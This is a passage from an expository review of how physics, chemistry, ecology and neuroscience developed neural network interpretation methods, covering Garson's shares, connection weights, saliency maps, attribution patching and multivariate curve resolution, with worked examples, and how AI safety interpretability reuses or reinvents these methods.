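# Neural network interpretation methods developed in physics, chemistry and neuroscience, and their use in AI safety research

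## Network interpretation and the fields that practise it

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following written rules. It stores what it learns as a large set of numbers, and even people who can see all of them usually cannot say how the network reaches its answers. An interpretation method is a procedure that takes a trained network, or recordings from one, and produces a statement about what its parts do or which inputs matter. Several sciences have developed such methods for their own purposes, and more than once two sciences have arrived at the same method.

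An early example comes from drug chemistry. Aoyama and Ichikawa (1991), in *Obtaining the Correlation Indices between Drug Activity and Structural Parameters*, trained networks to link the properties of molecules in two drug families, carboquinones and benzodiazepines, to their activity. They then measured how much the output changed as each input changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied nearly the same method to a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. Their inputs were pixels, and they displayed the measurements as a saliency map, an image that marks the pixels that most affect the classification. None of their thirteen references is a chemistry paper. Whether that omission matters depends on the details of the methods.

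### Inside a network

A network's inputs are numbers: measured properties of a molecule, say, or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Between the inputs and the outputs stand the hidden units, which many authors call neurons. A hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed curve, σ. The value that comes out is the unit's activation on that input. Two formulas describe a network with one layer of hidden units and a single output $y$:

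$$a_j = \sigma(z_j) \quad \text{with} \quad z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i, \qquad\qquad y = \sum_j v_j\,a_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th input, $a_j$ is the activation of the $j$-th hidden unit, and $w$ and $v$ are the weights into and out of the hidden units. (Real networks also add a constant to each sum.)

Training sets a network's weights by comparing its output with the right answer on many examples and slightly adjusting every weight in the direction that reduces the error. To find that direction, the training algorithm computes a gradient, the list of rates at which one quantity changes as each of several others changes. The standard method is backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back towards the inputs. Researchers interpreting a network can use the same method to calculate how the output changes with the inputs while the weights stay fixed.

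$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j v_j\,\sigma'(z_j)\,w_{ji}$$

Each hidden unit's contribution to the gradient is its outgoing weight, times the slope of σ at the unit's current total, times its incoming weight from $x_i$. Because the slope changes with the total, the weights alone are a poor guide to the gradient. If σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, for example, consider a unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1. When the total is 0, the curve is steep and the gradient is 0.5. When the total is 5, the curve is nearly flat and the gradient is about 0.013, though the weights are the same. The gradient therefore describes the network's response near one input, and it can be tiny for an input variable that matters a good deal.

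A single unit in a modern, many-layered network often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. If a layer has a thousand units, its activations on one input are a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed weighted combination of the units.

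Most recent work concerns the transformer, the type of network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word or word fragment in a text, and each layer adds to these numbers in two steps. Attention first carries information from one position in the text to another, and a block of ordinary hidden units then transforms the list at each position separately.

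### Why chemists, neuroscientists and physicists interpret networks

Chemists came to the problem through measurement. An instrument may record how strongly a sample absorbs light at a hundred wavelengths, and the chemist wants to work out from those numbers what is in the sample. *Vocabulary of concepts and terms in chemometrics (IUPAC Recommendations 2016)* (Hibbert, 2016) defines chemometrics as the science of relating measurements on a chemical system to the state of that system by mathematical or statistical methods. Svante Wold of Umeå University first used the word in 1971, and he and Bruce Kowalski formed a society for the subject three years later. Hibbert insists that chemometrics should extract information from measured data and leave out theoretical calculation. That restriction probably makes its methods easier to use in other fields, since a procedure that needs only a table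 of numbers can be applied to data from any source.

QSAR, short for quantitative structure–activity relationships, predicts a molecule's activity from its structure. The entry *quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR)* in the IUPAC Gold Book, the international chemistry union's dictionary of terms, notes that people often treat the subject as equivalent to chemometrics. A prediction alone is of limited use to a drug chemist, who must make a new molecule and needs to know which property to change. Ordinary regression gives one coefficient per property, but a network has no such coefficients, so Aoyama and Ichikawa devised their index to fill the gap. The index also spread beyond their paper. PSDD, a network simulator for drug design whose description survives on the computational chemistry website CCL, offers the derivative of each output with respect to each input as a standard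 option. *Analysis of the Internal Representations Developed by Neural Networks for Structures*, submitted in 1999 by Micheli, Sperduti and colleagues, instead studied what a network represented internally after learning from the structures of benzodiazepines. Ecologists met the same difficulty as the chemists when they replaced regression with networks, because they wanted to know which properties of a habitat affect a species.

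Computational neuroscientists build mathematical models of brains and try to infer what a whole network of cells computes from experiments on those cells. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, describes one such explanation, which attributes the eyes' ability to hold a steady position to a group of neurons whose connections to one another sustain the signal. To reach such explanations, neuroscientists measure what single neurons respond to, compare patterns of activity across populations, and damage or silence parts of the network to see what fails. These methods also work on artificial networks, where they are far easier to apply because the experimenter can read every activation exactly and repeat the same trial as often as necessary.

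Connectomics maps the neurons in a brain and the connections between them, often from electron microscope images. The map records only structure. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of what neuroscience might offer AI safety, combines it with recordings of neural activity when describing how to build a detailed simulation of a brain. People who study artificial networks already have the complete wiring diagram in the weights, but they still have to find out what the network computes.

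Physicists want laws as well as predictions, so some of them interpret a trained network by turning it back into a formula. A network trained on the motions of planets might forecast next year's positions very accurately, but a physicist would still want the equation, because other people can check it and apply it to cases unlike the training data. Other physicists study the network itself, and analyse its many interacting units with the mathematics they already use for many interacting particles.

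### AI safety interpretability, 2020 to 2026

AI safety research aims to produce AI systems that help people and do not harm them. Mineault and colleagues place interpretability under what they call assurance, which means verifying that a system operates as intended. AI safety interpretability is research on the internals of AI models done to reduce the risk from them. Most of it happens at AI laboratories, nonprofits and linked academic groups. Much of it is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the internal parts and steps that produce it. A great deal of other interpretability research in machine learning has different motives. Simonyan and colleagues, for instance, wanted to visualise what an image classifier had learned and to locate objects in photographs, and their paper does not mention risk from AI.

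The programme took its present shape in 2020, when Chris Olah, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and colleagues proposed to study image networks neuron by neuron and connection by connection. They looked for circuits, subsets of a network's parts and connections that carry out a particular task. Researchers then moved to language models and found circuits for small jobs, such as continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). By mid-2024 sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for a podcast, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. He also reports Nanda's view that the most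 ambitious version of the project is probably dead. Nanda's team acted on that view, and in December 2025 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues, announced that the team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that tries to solve safety problems directly. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss problems. Barez and colleagues now count six research programmes in the field. They find no standard way to evaluate any of its methods, and they call the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer "largely untested".

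Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, report that most early mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs and forums rather than in journals. It developed apart from other interpretability work, which annoyed language-processing researchers who saw their own methods rediscovered. In the Web of Science database, they found 23 publications from 2024 under mechanistic interpretability and machine learning, against 960 under interpretable machine learning. The first figure is surely too low because, as they point out, research databases do not list blog posts and many relevant papers never use the name. Counts of citations between fields based on these databases will have the same gap.

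### Borrowed, reinvented or unused

Claims that one field has repeated another's work are often vague. The Transmitter essay says that machine learning researchers who do not borrow from neuroscience "often end up reinventing similar tools", but "similar" could mean anything from an identical equation to a loose resemblance. Four checks make such a claim precise enough to test.

Publication dates settle which work came first. It is harder to tell whether two methods use the same mathematics or only similar mathematics, and this requires comparing their formulas. Names are little help, since Hibbert notes that even different branches of chemistry sometimes use different terms for one concept. The chemists' index was a divided difference, the change in the output divided by the change in an input. The image researchers took a derivative, which is what a divided difference becomes as the change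 in the input shrinks towards zero, so the mathematics is substantially the same. Two methods are only similar if they both rank the parts of a network by importance but compute different quantities.

The next check is whether the later paper's reference list contains an intermediate source. Simonyan and colleagues credit a 2010 machine learning paper by Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique, so they did not present the idea as wholly new. The last check, which matters most in practice, is what the older field knew that the later one lacked. Often the valuable part is knowing when a method's scores mislead, but that knowledge may not transfer. A warning that chemists learned from small tables of molecules could be irrelevant to a network trained on 1.2 million photographs, or it could apply with more force, depending on the details.

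A method is borrowed if researchers took it from another field and cited that field. It is reinvented if researchers published it again, with substantially the same mathematics, without citing the earlier work. It is unused if another field has it and it would apply to AI models, but AI safety researchers have made little use of it. Each label describes a relation between two fields, so one method can have several labels. Judging by the 2013 reference list, computer vision researchers reinvented the chemists' gradient. AI safety researchers then took the saliency map from computer vision and cited it, as Barez and colleagues do, so it counts as borrowed in AI safety, although by then the chemists were no longer cited.

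A missing citation doesn't show that researchers were unaware of earlier work, or that the omission did any harm. They may have known the work and thought it too distant to mention, or cited a nearer source instead. Gradient methods may have required very little knowledge of earlier work, because anyone who trains networks already has a procedure for computing derivatives, and applying it to the inputs is a small step. The omission did harm only if later researchers made a mistake, or spent effort, that the earlier literature would have saved them. Anyone who claims this should be able to name the mistake and the paper that warned against it. Even when researchers do cite a paper, the citation doesn't prove that they absorbed its warnings.

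## Input importance in chemistry and ecology, and saliency maps

Neural networks lack the regression coefficients that would show how much each input matters, so from 1991 chemists and ecologists proposed substitutes. Some measured how the output responded when an input changed, and others were calculated from the weights alone. A score calculated from the weights alone can be badly wrong, even in a network small enough to check by hand.

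### Change in output per change in input

Aoyama and Ichikawa first tried to obtain ordinary correlation coefficients between a network's inputs and its outputs, found this difficult, and settled for the divided difference. The calculation takes two runs of the network. The chemist enters a molecule's properties and records the output $O$, then changes one property by a small amount and records the output again:

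$$\frac{\Delta O}{\Delta x_i} = \frac{O(x_1,\dots,x_i+\Delta x_i,\dots,x_n) - O(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{\Delta x_i}$$

The result is much like a regression coefficient. Its sign gives the direction of the effect and its size the change in activity per unit of the property, but both hold only near the molecule being examined.

Aoyama and Ichikawa also altered the network, computing their index with an "unsaturated sigmoid" and training the network by a new procedure based on "neuron fatigue". Presumably they wanted to keep hidden units off the flat ends of the S-shaped curve, where the index would be close to zero however important the input was. Their companion paper in the same issue, *Basic Operating Characteristics of Neural Networks When Applied to Structure-Activity Studies* (1991), traced both the merits of networks and a few of their faults to the curve's nonlinearity.

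On the carboquinones and benzodiazepines, the divided differences matched the coefficients from multiple regression. This suggests the arithmetic was correct, but is a weak test of the method. Regression coefficients are only right if the relationship is roughly linear, and in that case the chemist has little need for a network. If the two methods had disagreed, the comparison could not have shown which was wrong.

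### Garson's shares and connection weights

Also in 1991, the political scientist G. David Garson published a shortcut in the magazine AI Expert. His algorithm needs no molecules or other data, only the weights. It takes the size of each hidden unit's outgoing weight and divides it among the inputs in proportion to the sizes of their incoming weights. An input's importance is the sum of its portions, as a share of the total. In the notation used earlier, with $w_{ji}$ for the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$ and $v_j$ for the unit's outgoing weight, the usual form is:

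$$G_i = \frac{\sum_j |v_j|\,\dfrac{|w_{ji}|}{\sum_k |w_{jk}|}}{\sum_j |v_j|}$$

The shares add up to 100%, which makes them easy to report. But the formula discards every plus and minus sign, so it doesn't account for routes through the network that cancel each other out.

The ecologists Julian Olden and Donald Jackson kept the signs. Their connection weight method (2002), which R Documentation's *olden* describes as a ready-made function for the statistics language R, multiplies the two weights along each route from an input to the output and adds up the products:

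$$C_i = \sum_j v_j\,w_{ji}$$

A small network shows why the signs of the weights matter. Inputs A and B feed two linear hidden units, which pass on their totals unchanged. A's weights into the two units are 2 and 2, and B's are 1 and −1, so the units hold 2A + B and 2A − B. With outgoing weights of 1 and −1, the output is (2A + B) − (2A − B), or 2B, so A has no effect. Connection weights give A a score of 2 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 0 and B a score of 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, which match their effects on the output. Garson's algorithm ignores signs and assigns A two thirds of each unit's outgoing weight, because 2 is two thirds of 2 + 1. It therefore ranks A first, with 67% to B's 33%, although A is irrelevant to the output.

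Olden and Jackson's score is the gradient, $\sum_j v_j\,\sigma'(z_j)\,w_{ji}$, with every slope $\sigma'(z_j)$ set to 1. In a linear network the slopes are already 1, so the score equals the gradient. Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke (2020), in *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*, use matrices to make the same point, that a linear network with one hidden layer reduces to a linear regression and its connection weights are the regression coefficients.

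Olden and Jackson also used a randomization test to check whether a score was larger than chance would produce. The analyst starts with a trained network and the score of each input, then shuffles the outcomes among the samples, which destroys any real relationship with the inputs. The analyst retrains the network from the same starting weights and records the new scores. After hundreds of repetitions, the fraction of shuffled scores at least as large as the real one shows how easily chance could have produced it. *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks* notes that Garson's measure has no such indication of significance, and suggests using the test to remove connections that make no significant difference. The test works with Garson's shares as well as with connection weights, but it can't detect whether a formula measures the wrong quantity. It also requires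 hundreds of rounds of training, which is easy for a network with a dozen inputs but infeasible for a large language model.

### The 2004 comparison

A 2003 review compared eight importance methods on real ecological data. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, objected that nobody knows the true importance of the variables in such data, so the comparison could not show which method was accurate. They simulated data with known relationships and compared each method's ranking of the variables with the true one. The connection weights method had an average similarity to the true ranking of 0.92, against 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. It was also the only method that consistently ranked all the variables correctly; the others identified only the first few or none. Garson's algorithm, the method ecologists used most, performed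 worst.

Garson's poor result is expected because the formula is flawed, as the example above shows, and more data would not help. The success of connection weights may not generalise, because the method leaves out the slopes. This does little harm if a network is close to linear over the range of the data, as it could easily be for simulated relationships. When Mendez and colleagues applied connection weights to networks with S-shaped units, on two published sets of metabolite measurements, the method picked out much the same metabolites as a linear method did. This would be expected if the networks had learned something nearly linear.

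In a strongly nonlinear network the score can fail completely. Suppose the two hidden units in the example are rectified units, a type common in modern networks, which pass on a positive total and output zero otherwise. When A is 1 and B is 0, both totals are positive and the output is still 2B. When A is 0 and B is 1, the second unit's total is −1, so the unit is off and the output nearby is 2A + B. A now matters twice as much as B. No weight has changed, so neither weight-based score has changed either:

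| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True effect, linear units | 0 | 2 |
| True effect, rectified units, near A = 1, B = 0 | 0 | 2 |
| True effect, rectified units, near A = 0, B = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Connection weights, in every case | 0 | 2 |
| Garson's shares, in every case | 67% | 33% |

Garson's shares fit the third row only by luck. No score computed from the weights alone can be right for both inputs to the rectified network. The gradient gives the true effect in all three rows because it includes the slopes.

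Ecologists found evidence of this limit too. In *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007) simulated linear and nonlinear relationships, and some with correlated inputs. Their method replaced one input at a time with random values and measured how much the network's predictions deteriorated. It ranked the inputs correctly on every data set and did at least as well as connection weights. The 2004 result is therefore strong evidence against Garson's algorithm but weaker evidence for connection weights.

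One can extend connection weights to more layers by multiplying the weights along every path, as *Type 2 diabetes prediction without labs* does for a network with two hidden layers. That study trained 50 networks for each outcome and took the median score to make the results more stable. But each additional layer makes the problem worse by adding slopes that the product leaves out. In a transformer, the strength of the connection between two positions in a text also depends on the text itself, so there is no fixed set of paths to multiply along.

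Olden and Jackson's product of weights is still exact wherever a network is linear, and AI safety researchers use products of the same form there. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) multiplied the weights out of one part of a transformer by the weights into a later part, and called the result "virtual weights". Garson's algorithm has no comparable use in AI safety.

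### Garson's algorithm after 2004

Other sciences kept using Garson's method. In October 2025 Kiasadr, Sajjadi and Baghayeri, in *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols*, applied it to a network that estimates the concentrations of two pollutants from two electrical signals. They cite a 2013 textbook by Garson on hierarchical linear modelling, a different subject, instead of the 1991 article. *Prediction of thermodynamic properties of aqueous carbohydrates solution* applies the method to sugar solutions, and *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* applies it to towns. Convenience probably explains much of this continued use. The happiness paper says the method's key advantage is that it needs no additional training, and *Prediction of speed of sound of deep eutectic solvents* describes weight-based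 methods as simpler and requiring less computation than methods that disturb the inputs.

These papers define Garson's algorithm differently, so readers have to check a study's formula to know what was computed. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* gives the formula above. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* reports that Garson's original omitted the outgoing weights and that a modified version added them. Mendez and colleagues include the outgoing weight in both the numerator and the denominator, where it cancels, so a hidden unit with almost no influence on the output counts as much as any other. The formulas printed in the papers on sugar solutions and on solvents don't take the absolute value of the outgoing weight, so in the two-input example they divide zero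 by zero. The diabetes study attributes its measure to Garson, but its formula keeps the signs, as Olden and Jackson's does.

### Reading the hidden units

Chemists had meanwhile become dissatisfied with lists of important inputs. Nord and Jacobsson (1998), in *A novel method for examination of the variable contribution*, complained that networks offered no simple way to interpret each variable's contribution, and proposed several algorithms for doing so. In 2005 the Journal of Chemical Information and Modeling published at least three papers on the problem. Guha and Jurs (2005), in *Interpreting Computational Neural Network QSAR Models*, ranked molecular properties by sensitivity analysis, changing one property at a time and observing the effect on the network's predictions. They tested this on three published data sets for which chemists had already built both linear and network models.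 *Studying the explanatory capacity of artificial neural networks* (2005) combined connection weights with the derivatives of the output. A ranking of properties can show that a property matters, but not for which molecules it matters or how one property offsets another.

Guha, Stanton and Jurs (2005), in *Interpreting Computational Neural Network Quantitative Structure−Activity Relationship Models*, tried to interpret a network's hidden units the way chemists interpret the components in partial least squares. This standard method in chemometrics compresses many correlated measurements into a few components. Each component is a weighted sum of the measurements, chosen to follow the quantity that the chemist wants to predict. Chemists read the components in order of how much they explain. The first shows the main trend and the molecules that follow it, and the next often accounts for molecules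 that the main trend missed. Hidden units are natural counterparts to these components, since a linear network with one hidden layer differs from partial least squares only in how its weights are calculated. Guha and colleagues used the weights, and the constants added to each unit's sum, to rank the hidden units by their contribution to the output. They could then read each unit's incoming weights as a chemist reads a component.

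The method has two drawbacks. Interpreting units as components in effect treats the network as linear, so it may miss the details that only a nonlinear model can capture, and those details are usually the reason for using a network. The method also works only for fully connected networks with a single hidden layer. Either drawback rules out using it on a transformer.

Nearly twenty years later, Walter, Webb and Gillet (2024), in *Interpreting Neural Network Models for Toxicity Prediction by Extracting Learned Chemical Features*, studied hidden units again with a better test. Their networks predicted whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria, as measured by the Ames test. Toxicologists know many of the substructures responsible, such as a nitro group attached to an aromatic ring. Walter and colleagues therefore labelled more than 7,000 compounds with Derek Nexus, an expert system that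 applies rules for toxic substructures and reports which atoms triggered each rule. A network trained on these labels can be wrong about chemistry, but the atoms that determined each label are known.

For each of the network's 512 hidden units, the researchers collected the training compounds that activated it unusually strongly and the 10% of input fragments with the highest weights into it. They then searched those compounds for combinations of those fragments. This produced 39,164 substructures, typically more than a hundred per unit, which covered 101 of the 102 toxic patterns in the training data. To explain a single prediction, they scored each hidden unit with integrated gradients, a method from machine learning that averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. They then spread each unit's score over the compound's atoms that belonged to any of that unit's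 substructures.

They scored each explanation by how well it ranked the atoms. A score of 1 meant that every atom in the toxic substructure outranked every other atom, and a random order scored about 0.5. The median was 0.935 for the hidden-unit method and 0.964 for integrated gradients applied directly to the inputs. When every toxic pattern counted equally, so that common ones did not dominate, the medians were 0.903 for the hidden-unit method and 0.894 for the input method. On a network trained on real Ames results, the input method was slightly ahead on every measure. Each method did better on some patterns, so reading the hidden units helped in some cases but did not produce better explanations overall.

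One hidden unit responded to both azides and acridine, which are chemically quite different, while Walter and colleagues extracted substructures containing an aromatic nitro group from 213 of the 512 units. For many compounds, the explanation used less than a fifth of the positive scores because the most active units had no stored substructure that matched. Explanations that used more of the scores were no better on average, perhaps because so many units carried the same information that a few were enough. In a network with two hidden layers, most units in the second layer tracked only whether a compound was toxic, and Walter and colleagues did not try to extract substructures from them. They also point out that when an explanation doesn't match the known answer, the explanation may be wrong, or the network may have made its prediction for the wrong reason.

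Walter and colleagues borrowed their approach from machine learning, crediting *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), in which Chris Olah and colleagues combined pictures of what hidden units respond to with scores for how much each unit contributed. To their knowledge, nobody in chemistry had tried this before. That may well be true of this combination, and extracting substructures uses different mathematics from ranking units by their weights. Still, chemists lost track of earlier work in their own field as well as in others. None of Walter and colleagues' 68 references is to Guha, Garson, Olden or Aoyama, although Guha's papers on the same problem had appeared in the same journal.

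### Saliency maps

Simonyan and colleagues began from the same place as the chemists, with a linear model whose weights show directly how much each input matters. An image classifier is far from linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the coefficients of that function are the gradient. If $S_c$ is the network's score for class $c$, and $I_{ijk}$ is the brightness of colour channel $k$ in the pixel at row $i$ and column $j$, the saliency of the pixel is:

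$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}}\right|$$

One pass of backpropagation gives the value for every pixel. Like Garson's algorithm, the formula discards signs, but only after backpropagation has added up the signed effects of all routes through the network. Opposing effects therefore still cancel, and A's score in the two-input example would still be zero. Because the final value has no sign, the map cannot show whether brightening a pixel makes the class more or less likely.

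The researchers tested their maps by using them to find objects. They took the most salient pixels as a sample of the object's colours and the least salient as a sample of the background, and a segmentation program then drew the boundary. In a 2013 competition, the method failed to locate the object in 46.4% of images. The winner, which had learned from images with the objects marked, failed in 29.9%. Simonyan's network had learned only from class labels, so the result is evidence that the maps point towards the right part of the picture. It is less clear that they show what the network relied on. The result depended partly on the segmentation program, and a map that only traced prominent edges might also have done fairly well. Later researchers checked that possibility by randomizing the network's weights.

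Of the paper's thirteen references, only the 2010 paper by Baehrens and colleagues provides a link to chemistry. Its main practical example was molecular toxicity. They trained a classifier to predict the results of the Ames test, and used the gradient to show which molecular properties pushed a given compound towards a prediction of toxic or harmless. Three of them, Timon Schroeter, Katja Hansen and Klaus-Robert Müller, had helped to publish a standard collection of Ames results the year before, and Walter and colleagues later used a version of that collection. So the gradient method reached computer vision partly by way of toxicology. The fields were therefore less separate than the titles in the reference list suggest, although this link to chemical data does not show that the method came from Aoyama and Ichikawa's 1991 index.

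### Attribution patching in language models

Researchers who study language models often want to know which internal parts affected the output, more than which words did. A common method is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, for example "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The researcher then runs it on a prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in", replaces one activation with its stored value, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". This is close to the chemists' divided difference, except that the change is made to an internal activation and its size is the full difference between that activation's values on two real prompts. Each part needs a separate run, so testing every part of a large model takes a great many runs.

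Neel Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, replaced all those runs with a gradient. If $a$ is an activation in the run that the researcher would alter, $a^*$ is its value in the other run, and $m$ is the measure of the output, then the estimated effect of the patch is:

$$\Delta m \approx (a^* - a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Two ordinary runs and one backpropagation pass give this estimate for every part of the model at once. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the same formula to the connections between parts and recovered known circuits better than a slower method that tested connections one at a time.

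The shortcut brings back the difficulty that Aoyama and Ichikawa seem to have designed their network to avoid. In the earlier example, the logistic unit's gradient falls from 0.5 to about 0.013 as its total rises from 0 to 5. Suppose a patch causes that rise by raising the unit's input from 0 to 2.5. The output then goes from 0.50 to 0.99, a change of 0.49. The formula predicts a change of 1.25, more than twice the true effect, if the gradient comes from the run where the input is 0. It predicts 0.03, about a fifteenth of the true effect, if the gradient comes from the run where the input is 2.5.

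Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found this problem in real language models. Attention passes through a function that flattens out when one position receives nearly all the weight, and the gradient there is so small that attribution patching can miss parts that matter. Their corrected version, AtP\*, recalculates that step exactly. They also found that attribution patching can miss parts because of cancellation. An activation can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and if the two effects have opposite signs and nearly cancel, a small error in either can make the estimate close to zero when the real effect is not. Attribution patching can therefore overestimate cancellation, which Garson's algorithm ignores altogether. To correct for this, AtP\* computes the estimate repeatedly, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages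 the sizes of the results.

Another remedy is to average the gradient over the whole change instead of taking it at one end. This is the integrated gradients method that Walter and colleagues used:

$$\Delta m_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m\big(x' + \beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\beta$$

Here $x'$ is the starting point, $x$ is the end point, and $\beta$ runs from one to the other. For the logistic unit, the average is exactly 0.49. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) used such an average to score the connections in language models. The circuits they found reproduced the full model's behaviour better than those from plain attribution patching, but the method requires several gradient calculations instead of one.

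In *RelP*, Jafari and colleagues (2025) described a more recent variant, relevance patching, which replaces the ordinary gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. Müller, one of the toxicity researchers of 2010, had helped to develop that method for image classifiers in 2015. In one test on GPT-2 Large, an older language model, the scores from attribution patching for one type of component had almost no correlation with the results of activation patching, while the correlation for relevance patching was about 0.96.

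Relevance propagation resembles Garson's algorithm more than it resembles a gradient. It starts with the output and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each part contributed. Its basic rule for the relevance $R_i$ of an input is:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,w_{ji}}{\sum_k x_k\,w_{jk}}\,R_j$$

Garson divided up the outgoing weights in the same way, but used their absolute values, whereas this rule uses signed contributions for a particular input. In the linear example, using signed contributions makes Garson's method of dividing importance give the right answer. When A and B both equal 1, the hidden units have values of 3 and 1 and contribute 3 and −1 to the output. A receives two thirds of 3 from the first unit and twice −1 from the second, for a total of 0. B receives 1 from each unit, for a total of 2.

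## Separating mixed signals in chemistry and visual neuroscience, and sparse autoencoders

An importance score is less useful when the part of the network it describes responds to more than one thing. A score for the hidden unit that responded to both azides and acridine, for example, cannot distinguish between them. Chemists have long had the same problem with their instruments, which record the sum of the signals from every substance in a sample. Neuroscientists studying vision took up a version of the problem in 1996, and AI safety researchers followed in 2023 with sparse autoencoders. In all three fields, researchers have to recover the individual signals from their sums, and often more than one set of signals gives the same sums.

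### Mixture spectra and rotational ambiguity

By the Lambert–Beer law, the light that a mixture absorbs at each wavelength is the sum of what its substances absorb, each in proportion to its concentration. Suppose a chemist records a mixture's spectrum, its absorption at every wavelength, several times during a reaction and enters each spectrum as a row in a table $D$. Then:

$$D = C\,S^{T}$$

Each column of $C$ holds one substance's concentrations, and each row of $S^{T}$ holds that substance's pure spectrum. The chemist knows only $D$ and wants to find both factors. Concentrations and absorptions can't be negative, so this is a non-negative matrix factorization problem. Lawton and Sylvestre analysed it for two substances in 1971, and chemists now use the name multivariate curve resolution for the methods that followed.

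The difficulty is that for any invertible matrix $T$,

$$D = (C\,T)\,(T^{-1}S^{T})$$

The two matrices cancel, so the new concentrations and spectra fit the data exactly as well as the old ones. Chemists call this rotational ambiguity, although $T$ need not be a rotation. Requiring non-negative factors rules out many choices of $T$, but usually not all.

Two samples measured at two wavelengths are enough to show it:

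$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1-t\\1&2-t\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&t\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The equation holds for every $t$, and no entry is negative when $t$ is from 0 to 1. Call the substances P and Q. If $t$ is 0, P absorbs only at the first wavelength and both samples contain both substances. If $t$ is 1, P absorbs equally at both wavelengths and the first sample is pure P. These are different chemical claims, and measuring the same samples more precisely would not help to choose between them. Q's spectrum can also vary, from (0, 1) to (½, 1).

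Schröder, Sawall and colleagues, in *Comparative multivariate curve resolution study in the area of feasible solutions*, showed what this does to working software. They simulated a reaction in which X turns into Y and back, and Y turns into Z, and gave the resulting spectra to several standard programs. Three of the programs also estimated the reaction's rate constants:

| | X to Y | Y to X | Y to Z | Relative error in reproducing the spectra |
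|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 4 | 1 | 2 | |
| MCR-ALS | 5.31 | 0.18 | 1.51 | 0.0000003 |
| ReactLab | 3.60 | 1.18 | 2.22 | 0.00002 |
| Kinetic hard-modelling | 4.34 | 0.82 | 1.85 | about 10⁻¹⁵ |

All three fits are nearly perfect, but all three sets of constants are wrong. In every row, the constants add up to about 7, and the first times the last is about 8. The spectra determine this sum and product but allow a range of values for the individual constants. On real infrared measurements of a rhodium-catalysed reaction, the programs' estimates of one constant ranged from 32 to 371, while their estimates of another all lay between 4.2 and 4.7. A chemist could not tell from the quality of the fit alone which of the two constants to trust.

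### How chemists narrow the range

One response is to report the whole range of possible solutions. Schröder and colleagues plotted each program's result inside the area of feasible solutions, a map of every non-negative factorization of the data. With three substances, the map is a region of a plane, and each point in it is one possible spectrum. In the two-sample example, this would mean reporting that P's absorption at the second wavelength is between zero and its absorption at the first.

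Chemists can also narrow the range with outside knowledge. They may know that a substance's concentration rises once and then falls, or that the reaction follows a certain rate law. Often they can buy one of the substances and measure it alone, which would determine $t$ in the example. *Reduction of the rotational ambiguity of curve resolution techniques under partial knowledge*, by Sawall, Fischer and colleagues, works out how one known spectrum or concentration profile restricts the others. A stretch of the data in which only one substance is present can serve the same purpose, under conditions that Rolf Manne set out in theorems published in 1995.

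Another possible constraint is sparsity, a preference for solutions with many zeros. *Exploring the effects of Lx-norm penalty terms in multivariate curve resolution methods* (2019) tested penalties of this type on chromatography and mass spectrometry data. In the two-sample example, if every spectrum is scaled to the same length, the solution with the smallest total concentration treats each sample as a single pure substance, with spectra proportional to (1, 1) and (1, 2). If the samples are really mixtures, the penalty gives the wrong answer because mixtures take more numbers to describe.

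The strongest remedy is a third dimension of data. Suppose $t$ is really 0, and the chemist measures both samples again under conditions that halve Q's signal and leave P's alone. With fluorescence, a different excitation wavelength could have such an effect. The second table is then:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

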